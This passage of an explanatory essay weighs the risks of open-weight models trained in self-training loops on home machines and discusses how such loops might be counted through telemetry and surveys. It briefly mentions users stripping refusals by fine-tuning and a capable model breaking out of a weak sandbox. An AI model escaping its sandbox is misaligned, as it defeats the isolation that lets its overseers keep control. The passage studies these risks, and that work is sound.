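The objection to open weights is that people who ignore the warnings or want the refusals gone can get the same files. For today's small loops the benefits seem larger than the harm, since the harm observed so far is mostly that models become less cautious, and a user who wants that can get it by ordinary fine-tuning. The balance would be worse for a model that could manage its own training and break out of a weak sandbox. OpenAI needed several layers of isolation for models of that kind, and few home users would build them.

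### How many loops are running

There seems to be no public count of self-training loops on private machines. Many people have the means to start one, but that gives no useful estimate of how many have done so or how many loops are running now.

Download figures for base models are a poor substitute for a count of self-training loops, because most people who download a model want to use it, not train it. Download figures for training code are more relevant, but one automated system can download the same code hundreds of times, and one download can lead to many runs or none. Counts of uploaded models miss private runs, and failed runs are especially likely to stay private. Sales of graphics cards mostly reflect demand for games and other work.

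The makers of training software could ask users to share anonymous statistics, such as the type of loop, the size of the model and the number of steps. People who value privacy would be the most likely to decline, so the number of loops reported would be a minimum. Researchers could also anonymously survey people who train models at home about whether anyone had read the rollouts or tested the model's refusals afterwards. Even a small survey would give a first idea of how often loops run without their owners watching, which can't be learned from download or sales figures.
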